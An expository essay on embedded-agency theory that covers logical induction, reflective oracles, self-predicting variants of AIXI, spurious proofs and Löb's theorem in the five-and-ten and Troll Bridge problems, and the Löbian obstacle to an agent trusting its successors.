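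If a trader could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would balance the market. The continuity rule forbids this switch, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see the price only to a limited precision. They can increase that precision over time, so the balancing price approaches 50 cents. In general, if χ<sub>*n*</sub> states that its own price on day *n* is below *p*, then ℙ<sub>*n*</sub>(χ<sub>*n*</sub>) approaches *p*.

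In a human comparison from Garrabrant and colleagues, a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "at ten tomorrow morning, you will assign this claim a probability below 80 per cent". If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability for it should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability should jump. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show the claim to be true. Reflective oracles, another device for reasoning about oneself, avoid the same kind of contradiction by giving random answers.

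A forecast can avoid the paradox and still fail to predict the outcome. Suppose the robot's program chooses the charger exactly when its own forecast of recharging is below 50 per cent. A mature inductor's forecast would be very near 50 per cent, so the customer would learn nothing from it. Afterwards, anyone who calculated the forecast to enough decimal places could tell what the robot had done.

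### What this guarantees by noon

These theorems all describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, so they guarantee nothing about tomorrow. A logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense. The robot could therefore satisfy the criterion and still be 99 per cent sure of the wrong decision at noon every day of its working life.

There is also no general way to find out how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. Someone could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching both for a proof and for a price that is still too low after the deadline for some margin. The search would find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide provability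 in general, so no program can supply the deadlines. Mercier and colleagues note that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but statisticians have some guarantees about how fast their errors shrink.

The algorithm is also too slow to use, because it searches for prices by brute force and considers every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they don't intend it for practical use, and compare it to Solomonoff's method of prediction, which is uncomputable but has been useful in theory. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls it a "partial solution". The algorithm also can't be directed at a particular question, so a robot with one question about noon would have to wait while it assigned probabilities to unrelated mathematical statements.

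Some results apply to a fixed amount of time, but they are discouraging. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers a system that has to say whether a program will halt within *T* steps, and may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. For every *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt in time, but an accurate system will answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost *T* steps itself. Such a program can run the system on its own code and do the opposite of any definite answer. People who trust the system can see that it won't give a definite answer, and therefore that the program won't halt in time.

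So no shortcut lets the robot answer every time-limited question about programs correctly and well in advance. But the theorem applies to definite answers that are never wrong, and the robot is only trying to find a good probability for an ordinary decision.

Researchers still use logical induction as a model of how to form beliefs about consequences an agent cannot compute. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses it in connection with agents that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about each other. An agent called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and its bounded versions treat a proof they almost finished the same as no proof at all. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" while the search continues.

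Garrabrant and colleagues also suggested a more practical version. A designer would choose a limited subject and a modest collection of very fast traders, instead of every efficient one, and find approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent. They hadn't tested whether this would work well. The robot could try it with a market in its own noon decisions, where one trader follows the 40 per cent rule, another runs the decision routine on a thousand plausible sets of conditions, and a third looks for kinds of day on which the other two are usually wrong. The theorems wouldn't cover such a small market, so the robot would have to judge it by how well it had predicted past noon decisions.

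## Can an agent be one of the hypotheses it reasons about?

An agent that learns by comparing hypotheses about the whole world can be only as good as those hypotheses, much as a market in forecasting methods can be only as good as its methods. The agent is part of the world, so the true hypothesis has to account for the agent, including how it compares hypotheses.

Jessica Taylor uses simple arithmetic to explain why it is hard for an agent to be one of the hypotheses it reasons about. Suppose an agent runs every program up to *l* bits long for up to *t* steps each. There are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> such programs, so the agent needs about 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps. If one of those programs is a hypothesis about the agent, it has only *t* steps to reason about a computation 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long. With *l* = 20 and *t* = one million, the program has a million steps to reason about an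 agent that uses about a trillion.

A faster computer doesn't close the gap between the number of steps the agent takes and the number it gives each program. If the agent gives each program ten times as many steps, it also takes ten times as many itself, so the ratio stays the same. If it considers programs one bit longer, the ratio doubles.

The main obstacle is time rather than memory. Once *l* is a few thousand, a hypothesis could easily contain a complete description of the agent, because "run every program of this length for this long" takes only a few lines of code. But the agent would cut that hypothesis off long before it had computed what the agent does. A hypothesis that only summarised the agent, as the robot's 40 per cent rule does, could finish in time, but it wouldn't be the exact truth.

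### When the truth is not on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and that the agent gives it a probability above zero. Game theorists call a similar condition a "grain of truth". It requires each player to give some probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

An agent can predict fairly well without realizability. In their discussion at MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian who mixes several hypotheses never does much worse than the best of them. Suppose the robot starts with equal trust in three self-models. The mixture then gives the robot's record of noon decisions, however long, at least a third of the probability that the best of the three gives it. In general, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior probability π(*h*) by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/π(*h*)) bits, which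 is about 1.6 bits here.

An agent loses other guarantees when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose the robot's noon decisions are really like tosses of a fair coin, but it considers only two hypotheses, that its chance of recharging each day is 40 per cent or that it is 60 per cent. Every recharge multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 1.5, and every delivery divides them by 1.5. After 100 noons, the numbers of recharges and deliveries will typically differ by about 10, which makes the odds about 58 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis or the other. Over later noons the odds will keep reversing forever, so the robot will repeatedly become confident of something false. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent without realizability may have uncalibrated probabilities and be badly wrong about averages, hidden variables and causes.

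AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs all computable environments, is itself uncomputable, so realizability fails in any world that contains it. It still predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, but the existing proofs that it acts well assume realizability. One assumes that the world is drawn from AIXI's own prior, in which case AIXI gets the highest expected reward almost by definition. Another is about a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting on it for a while. This agent eventually does nearly as well as possible in any environment that a program with a source of random numbers could generate, but no such program could generate an environment that contains AIXI.

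The same problem recurs if the agent has more computing power, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. A predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior must handle programs that run forever without output, so it needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether a program will stop. But a halting oracle works only for programs that don't use one themselves, and the predictor does. A stronger oracle could handle this predictor, but not a predictor that used the stronger oracle.

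### An oracle that covers its own users

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way out of this hierarchy. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. Someone gives it a program *M*, an input *x* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. For programs that always produce an output, the oracle *O* obeys two rules:

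$$P(M(x)=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,x,p)=1,$$
$$P(M(x)=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,x,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. If *M* might run forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Let *M* be a program that asks the oracle whether *M* outputs 1 with probability above ½, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above ½, the oracle would always answer 1, so *M* would never output 1. If 1 − *q* were below ½, the oracle would always answer 0, so *M* would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be ½, and *M* outputs 1 half the time.

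An agent can narrow down any probability by asking a reflective oracle repeated questions. It first asks whether the probability is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the first answer, and after ten questions it knows the probability to within a thousandth. It never has to run the program it is asking about, so a robot with such an oracle could find out tonight how likely its own program is to choose the charger at noon. This avoids the timing problem only because the oracle is imaginary and answers instantly.

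The oracle is slightly less far-fetched than it sounds. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program's estimates can converge on the oracle's answer probabilities, though with no known margin of error. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

### Matching pennies

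Reflective oracles also let agents reason about each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If each player tries to predict the other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. Even if they could finish, two definite predictions could not both be correct, because whichever player was going to lose would switch.

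Now suppose both players have the same reflective oracle. The first asks whether the second will choose heads with probability above ½, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second asks the same question about the first, and chooses tails if the answer is yes. Let *a* be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and *b* the probability that the second does.

- If *b* were above ½, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, so *b* would be 0.
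- If *b* were below ½, the first player would always choose tails. The second would then always choose heads, so *b* would be 1.

Both cases are contradictory, so *b* is ½. If *a* were anything other than ½, the second player would always make the same choice, so *a* is ½ too. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from a decision by either player to randomise.

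Wyeth and Hutter's paper with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor also considers players who don't know each other's strategies. It describes a set of strategies that includes every computable one, as well as the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set they face. Players who start with suitable beliefs over this set have a grain of truth, and in a repeated game they eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds each end up choosing heads about half the time.

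This result depends on exact ties, because a rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem equally good. Foster and Young showed that learning breaks down if the payoffs shift by tiny random amounts, because exact ties then almost never happen. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't allow such arbitrary shifts, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to produce the ties. That answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the oracle look even less like anything two real robots could have.

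The players must also share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify. They think the assumption is more reasonable for an agent predicting itself, or perhaps for parts of a single mind or members of one culture.

### Three ways to put AIXI among its own hypotheses

Reflective AIXI considers every environment that a program with a reflective oracle could generate. It is itself such a program, so its hypotheses can include a world that contains it. Fallenstein and colleagues show that its underlying predictor converges to perfect predictions in all such environments, including one that always produces whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability, where the perfect prediction is 50 per cent. If reflective AIXI learns that its world contains other agents like itself, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium with them.

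In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this agent, partly because it is limit-computable, a property nobody has shown AIXI to have. But they consider its unlimited computing power a serious weakness, because it makes it unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

The same paper examines joint AIXI, a simpler idea that uses no oracle and that Hutter had mentioned years earlier in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of its actions and observations, so it predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. But its actions come from an uncomputable process, which is not among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They show that joint AIXI can then fail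 to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next observation.

The Solomonoff prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Dividing each probability by their sum corrects this, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this correction, joint AIXI learns to predict the observations in any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the agent's actions. Nobody has shown whether this extends to environments that involve chance, or whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose the actions that confuse it.

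Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps separate beliefs about the environment and about itself. AIXI plans by searching through every possible sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI replaces this search with a forecast of its own behaviour. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it, the agent keeps a weighted mixture of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. If ζ is this mixture and ξ is its mixture of environments, it chooses

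$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a).$$

*Q* is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* after history *h* and from then on behaves as ζ predicts.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to accept an extra parcel. If it accepts and plugs itself in at midnight, it will gain one delivery, but if it accepts and doesn't plug itself in, it will lose three. It considers two policies equally likely, one that always plugs in at midnight and one that does so half the time. After it has plugged in on three nights running, the first policy is eight times as likely as the second, and the chance that it will plug in tonight is

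$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times1+\tfrac{1}{9}\times\tfrac12\approx0.94.$$

The expected gain from accepting is about 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 3, or roughly 0.8 deliveries. AIXI would count on a full delivery, because it would assume it could simply decide to plug in.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but they didn't construct a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a set using reflective oracles. They left open another assumption, that the agent's forecasts are reasonable for courses of action it doesn't take.

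### Radiation, swimming and twins

Self-prediction is most useful when an agent can't rely on controlling its future actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from its record that it misbehaves after entering them.

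The same lack of confidence can also stop an agent from doing something perfectly safe. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a second island and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose crossing is worth 10 points, staying put 0 and drowning −100. An agent that expects to swim with probability *p* will jump only if

$$10p-100(1-p)>0,$$

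which requires *p* to be above about 91 per cent. If it starts at 85 per cent, it will stay on the island forever and never see itself swim. An agent that planned ahead as AIXI does would jump and swim across. But such an agent couldn't make sense of the radiation.

The unproved assumption about Self-AIXI in effect rules this case out, because under it the agent already knows it would swim. Wyeth tried to replace it with the clearer assumption that the agent is already nearly certain to follow its own decision rule. He has since added a note that the proof is broken and that the theorem is probably false as stated.

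Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, propose a different repair. They make Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time, so that it keeps testing what it would do in situations it would otherwise avoid. They prove that this version eventually comes close to the best possible performance without the disputed assumption, as long as it has a grain of truth. However, their standard compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation onwards. An agent that has drowned meets this standard, because no policy could help it any more. Random exploration is therefore a poor remedy when a random action could drown the agent.

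Kim and Lee also introduce an agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each available action, and that reward depends partly on its own later behaviour. Suppose each reward counts for 1 per cent less than a reward one step earlier. AIQI will then eventually come within 0.1 of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it predicts its rewards over 917 steps, acts at random once in 10,000 steps, makes its predictions on a fine enough scale and has a grain of truth. The theorem doesn't bound how long this learning takes.

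AIQI can go wrong if it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose an engineer drives the robot by remote control for a month. The robot learns to predict how well each choice turns out when the engineer makes all the later choices. If the robot then takes over, those predictions may be wrong, because it may choose differently from the engineer.

Meulemans and colleagues are more interested in what an agent can learn about others from its self-model. Their agents consider whole universes that include themselves, so evidence about an agent's own actions can also be evidence about other agents. A universe with two copies of a program is simpler than one with two unrelated programs. If each program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies might take 1,010 bits in total, while two unrelated programs might take 2,000. The Solomonoff prior therefore favours universes in which agents resemble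 each other.

Suppose the robots from bays 3 and 7 meet at a lift. If both give way, each makes three extra deliveries. If both push ahead, each makes one. If only one pushes ahead, it makes five and the other makes none. In standard game theory each robot should push ahead, because it gains by doing so whatever the other does. But if a robot believes the other will make the same choice with probability *s*, it expects 3*s* deliveries from giving way and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from pushing ahead. It should then give way whenever *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The two robots run the same program, so *s* may well be higher than that.

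This evidential reasoning treats a robot's choice as evidence of what the other robot will do. Critics object that giving way doesn't cause the other robot to give way, so the robot should ignore the connection. Meulemans and colleagues accept the evidential view and define "embedded equilibria" to replace Nash equilibria for agents that reason this way. They prove that if their agents have a grain of truth, each will eventually follow a policy that is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs about the universe and itself. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so the swimmer's problem remains. They too use reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth for a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe.

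### Programs rather than parts

None of these agents has a full reductionist self-model. Reflective AIXI can treat itself as one program among others, and Self-AIXI represents itself as a mixture of policies. AIQI has only forecasts of its own rewards. The universes in Meulemans and colleagues' theory could simulate the robot's transistors, but the theory doesn't require this. A universe counts as a good hypothesis if it generates the right actions and observations, so any link from physics to experience is implicit in the program.

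Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described agents in more physical terms in 2012. In their most radical model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can change those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions reveals much about intelligence.

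So a theorem about self-prediction doesn't by itself give the robot a reason to trust its circuit diagram. At most, it would support trust in predictions about the robot's program or habits. As with logical induction, that trust wouldn't extend to the hardware.

### What a bounded version would have to show

Most of these agents also have unlimited computing power. A theory of bounded agents would have to explain how a hypothesis that runs for *t* steps can reliably predict anything about an agent that takes 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t* steps. Reflective oracles don't explain this, because they give a weak agent the exact probabilities of a much stronger agent's actions. Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that real systems will instead need uncertainty about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. Logical induction is one way to represent such uncertainty, but it has no useful bound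 on how long its estimates take to become accurate.

In *Forum Digest*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015) likewise called reflective oracles a useful model but not a complete solution. A bounded replacement would need hypotheses that the agent can find and evaluate with its limited computation, and that predict at least a summary of its behaviour. It would also need a limit on how long learning takes, and some assurance that the predictions stay accurate once the agent starts acting on them.

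In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard tries to avoid infinities from the start. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, so Hibbard allows only programs with finite memory, for which the halting problem is solvable. Hibbard also recognises another form of Taylor's difficulty, which is that an agent can't use its present resources to work out everything it would compute with greater ones.

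Hibbard's agent records how much value followed each of its past actions and treats those figures as extra observations. It then looks for the program that best accounts for the whole record, and picks the next action with the highest predicted value. This lets it learn how its results depend on its own resources. Similarly, a researcher found an approximate relation between a chess program's rating and how many moves ahead it searches, which lets people estimate an improved version's strength without building it. Hibbard's agent is finitely computable, but the computation needed to find the best program grows exponentially with the length of the agent's history. Hibbard also gives no theorem about how well a practical approximation would perform.

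The modest guarantee about mixtures may be the most useful one for the robot. If the robot has enough compute to run three self-models, it can combine them now and be sure of predicting almost as well as the best of them, without assuming that any is true. But if all three are poor, the mixture may be poor too. The guarantee also covers only predictions, so it doesn't show that the robot will do well by acting on them.

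### Judging an agent from outside

Some critics think this approach starts from the wrong standard. To establish that the robot has the best program its computer could run, someone would have to compare all the candidates, which takes far more computation than running any one of them. The robot can't do this, so only someone outside with a much bigger computer could apply the standard. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar complaint about Orseau and Ring's definition of intelligence, which relies on a superintelligent designer who chooses an agent to place in the world. An embedded agent can't take that designer's position outside the universe to work out how to think.

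Reflective AIXI is a partial answer, because it is as powerful as the standard used to judge it. In an online discussion of the objection, one critic granted this but replied that the theory then explains only why reflective AIXI is well designed, and can't be used to determine whether a real robot is.

Demski and Garrabrant defend idealized models with a story about a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that it is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people can run, not to be run itself. An engineer might similarly use a frictionless pulley to understand a real one. Wyeth adds that some problems of embedded agents, such as radiation corrupting their memory, have little to do with limits on computing power, so it may be useful to study them in an agent without those limits.

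But Wyeth also worries that a theory of unlimited agents would be a "theory of nothing", since any agent in a computationally limited universe is limited too. One could treat the unlimited agent as what real agents approach as their computers improve. However, the result might depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than its environment's. If it does, the agent may eventually be able to simulate everything around it. Otherwise, it may never get any closer to the unlimited agent.

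Demski and Garrabrant accept that an ideal can differ too much from the thing it is meant to explain. Reflective oracles seem to be a good ideal for one half of the robot's problem, because they show that an agent can have consistent beliefs about a world that reacts to those beliefs, and this result doesn't depend on the agent's size. They seem to be a bad ideal for the other half, which is how a small computation should reason about a large one, because an agent with an oracle never has to do that.

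## When is it safe to act on a prediction about oneself?

An agent can have consistent and accurate beliefs about itself and still make a bad choice because of them. The robot described earlier always goes left because it expects to go right only if its circuits are damaged. That mistake depends on the possibility of a rare physical fault, but a similar one can occur without any faults, chance events or missing information, even when the choice is simple enough for a small child to get right.

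### Proving that ten dollars is worth nothing

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Suppose it knows its own code well enough to work out that it will take the ten. To confirm that this is the better choice, it has to ask what would happen if it took the five. The usual method is to calculate a conditional probability, but as Demski and Garrabrant point out, if A is an action the agent is certain not to take, then

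$$P(B\,|\,A)=\frac{P(B\ \&\ A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

Formal logic gives an answer, but not a useful one. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If the agent takes the ten instead of the five, then "if it takes the five, it will get a million dollars" is true.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that makes the wrong choice for this reason. The agent, *A*, takes either 5 or 10, and its world, *U*, pays out the amount it takes. *A* can read its own code and the code of *U*. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if *A* takes 5, *U* pays *x*, and if *A* takes 10, *U* pays *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes 5, even though taking 10 would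 pay more.

Let P be the sentence "if *A* takes 5, *U* pays 5, and if *A* takes 10, *U* pays 0". The argument starts like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find a proof of P, or of some other sentence that favours the five, and it will take the five.
2. The world will pay 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent will not take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
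4. So if P is provable, P is true.

This shows only that a proof of P would make P true, not that there is such a proof. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, supplies the rest. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P.$$

The agent's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4, since they only describe what two short programs do. So it can prove □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The agent finds a proof and takes the five dollars.

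Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof that taking the ten dollars would pay nothing a "spurious proof", although its conclusion is true. The agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. More thinking won't correct the agent's mistake, because the proof is valid.

The example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the ten only by default. In a fairer example, the agent would search for proofs about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action the first proof shows to be better. In this world it would take the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world is harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent might find a spurious one first. A little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is only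 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

### Why Löb's theorem is true

Löb's theorem means that a consistent proof system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P" only for claims P that it can prove anyway, although most people would accept that a proof of any claim makes it safe to believe. For example, take P to be "0 = 1". A system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" has in effect proved its own consistency, since it can also prove that 0 = 1 is false. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

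The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such a sentence much as programmers construct a quine. Suppose the system has already proved □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose ψ is provable. The system can check proofs, so it is also provable that ψ is provable.
2. According to ψ, if ψ is provable then P. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of P.
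3. Since □P → P, P is true.
4. So if ψ is provable, then P. But that is exactly what ψ says, so the system has now proved ψ.
5. So ψ is provable, and by step 4, P follows.

### The chicken rule and the troll

One remedy for spurious proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. Suppose such an agent proved that taking the ten would pay 0. It can easily prove that taking the ten would pay 10, so it could combine the two to prove that it won't take the ten. It would then take the ten, so its proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true things, the agent can't find such a spurious proof.

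*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds a security reason for the rule. If an agent takes a certain action whenever it sees a proof that it will, an adversary can make it take that action by showing it such a proof. Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

However, the chicken rule also causes trouble. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll but can wade through a stream instead. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, this means that the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent. The agent uses Peano arithmetic for its proofs.

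| What the agent does | Peano arithmetic | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the bridge | Consistent | +10 |
| Crosses the bridge | Inconsistent | −10 |
| Takes the stream | Either | 0 |

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should apparently cross and collect its 10 points. This agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I will get that payoff", and chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can reason as follows:

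1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing leads to +10 or to 0.
3. So arithmetic proves two different payoffs for something I actually do, which makes it inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing leads to −10. It can also prove that the stream leads to 0, so it takes the stream.

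In one reader's sympathetic summary, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its arithmetic is consistent. But only an inconsistent arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Demski accepts that this reasoning isn't obviously insane. An agent that acts only on proofs can't reasonably be expected to cross a bridge it can't prove is safe.

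Demski objects to how the agent reaches its conclusion. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of an explosion, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski compares this to a chess player who rejects a move because only a terrible player would make it, and a terrible player would go on to lose. The player has to work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is terrible. Another commenter suggested that an observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to conclude that its arithmetic was inconsistent and to expect an explosion. The agent goes wrong by using this observer's inference to make its own choice.

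A second version shows more clearly that something has gone wrong. This agent has probabilities, and it is certain of anything it can prove. It chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that exception. If the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the exception will apply, the expected payoff from crossing should be

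$$0.99\times10-0.01\times10=9.8.$$

But suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent would then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so if it crossed, it would be because of the exception, and the troll would blow up the bridge. As before, it follows by Löb's theorem that crossing provably leads to −10. The agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion. Refusing is defensible for an agent that needs proof before it acts, but it seems a clear mistake for one that is supposed to weigh risks.

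So the chicken rule guards against spurious proofs, but it may also make an agent refuse to cross a bridge that is almost certainly safe. Demski doesn't recommend dropping the rule, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. The better solution would be a full account of what it means to ask what would happen if an agent did something it provably won't do, but nobody has one.

### Trying things at random

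An agent could also avoid proofs about its own actions by sometimes acting at random. If the robot goes right at the fork once in a thousand trips, it will eventually find out that the right-hand corridor is shorter. Demski and Garrabrant add that this works only if the robot can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it might treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

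Random exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action can have different consequences when it is unpredictable than when others know to expect it. For example, you might apply for a job guarding valuables with an interviewer who can read your source code. Stealing might pay well as a rare random act, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and might see no point in punishing a one-off. But if you concluded that you should steal whenever you could, the interviewer would see that in your code and wouldn't hire you.

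The troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. An agent that learns only from rewards might then never find out that crossing is safe, though it could still cross if it started out optimistic enough. An agent that also trusts proofs does worse. According to *Troll Bridge*, a decision-maker based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again.

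*Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this last claim, and some readers questioned it. One asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's starting wealth strongly favoured crossing. Another pointed out that the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply if "provable" means only "provable within the agent's time limit".

### Choosing before predicting

An agent can decide in advance how to respond to whatever it might learn, instead of predicting what it will do. Ismael's agents do something similar when they treat a decision as theirs to make. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, turns this into the general rule that an agent should, in any situation, take the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

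Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the advantage of commitment with a card game. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob can't see her face, but he is very good at predicting her. If her card is low, showing it seems best, because Bob will then say 0 and she will lose nothing. But if she shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. Her average loss will be 50 cents. If she commits to never showing her card, Bob will always say ½, and she will lose only 25 cents.

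Committing in advance also limits what other people can do with their predictions. A robot that always fulfills the predictions it hears is easy to predict, but the customer can control it by choosing which prediction to announce. If the robot decides how it will respond to each prediction before it hears any, it can choose responses that work to its own advantage.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* stresses that an updateless agent needn't be afraid of learning things, because it decides beforehand whether a piece of information should affect what it does. But it then has to foresee what it might learn, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent smaller than its world can. Choosing early doesn't get rid of spurious proofs either. An agent that can prove which plan it will choose has the same difficulty comparing plans as the first agent had comparing banknotes.

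### Trusting a later version of oneself

Suppose the robot has to decide whether to install an updated program from its engineers. The new program will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. The robot doesn't have time to check every action the program might take, so it tries to prove that any action the program proves safe is safe. If the new program uses the same axioms as the robot, this general claim includes □P → P for every safety claim P. If the robot could prove the general claim, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every safety claim, including "it is safe to drive down the stairs".

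Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) met this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* when they tried to design agents that would approve of building very similar agents. The obstacle is just as serious if the successor has stronger axioms. A robot can sometimes prove that a system with weaker axioms is reliable, but then each successor would have to be weaker than the last.

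This problem also arises outside proofs in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form self-referential sentences like ψ. These logics assume, for example, that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

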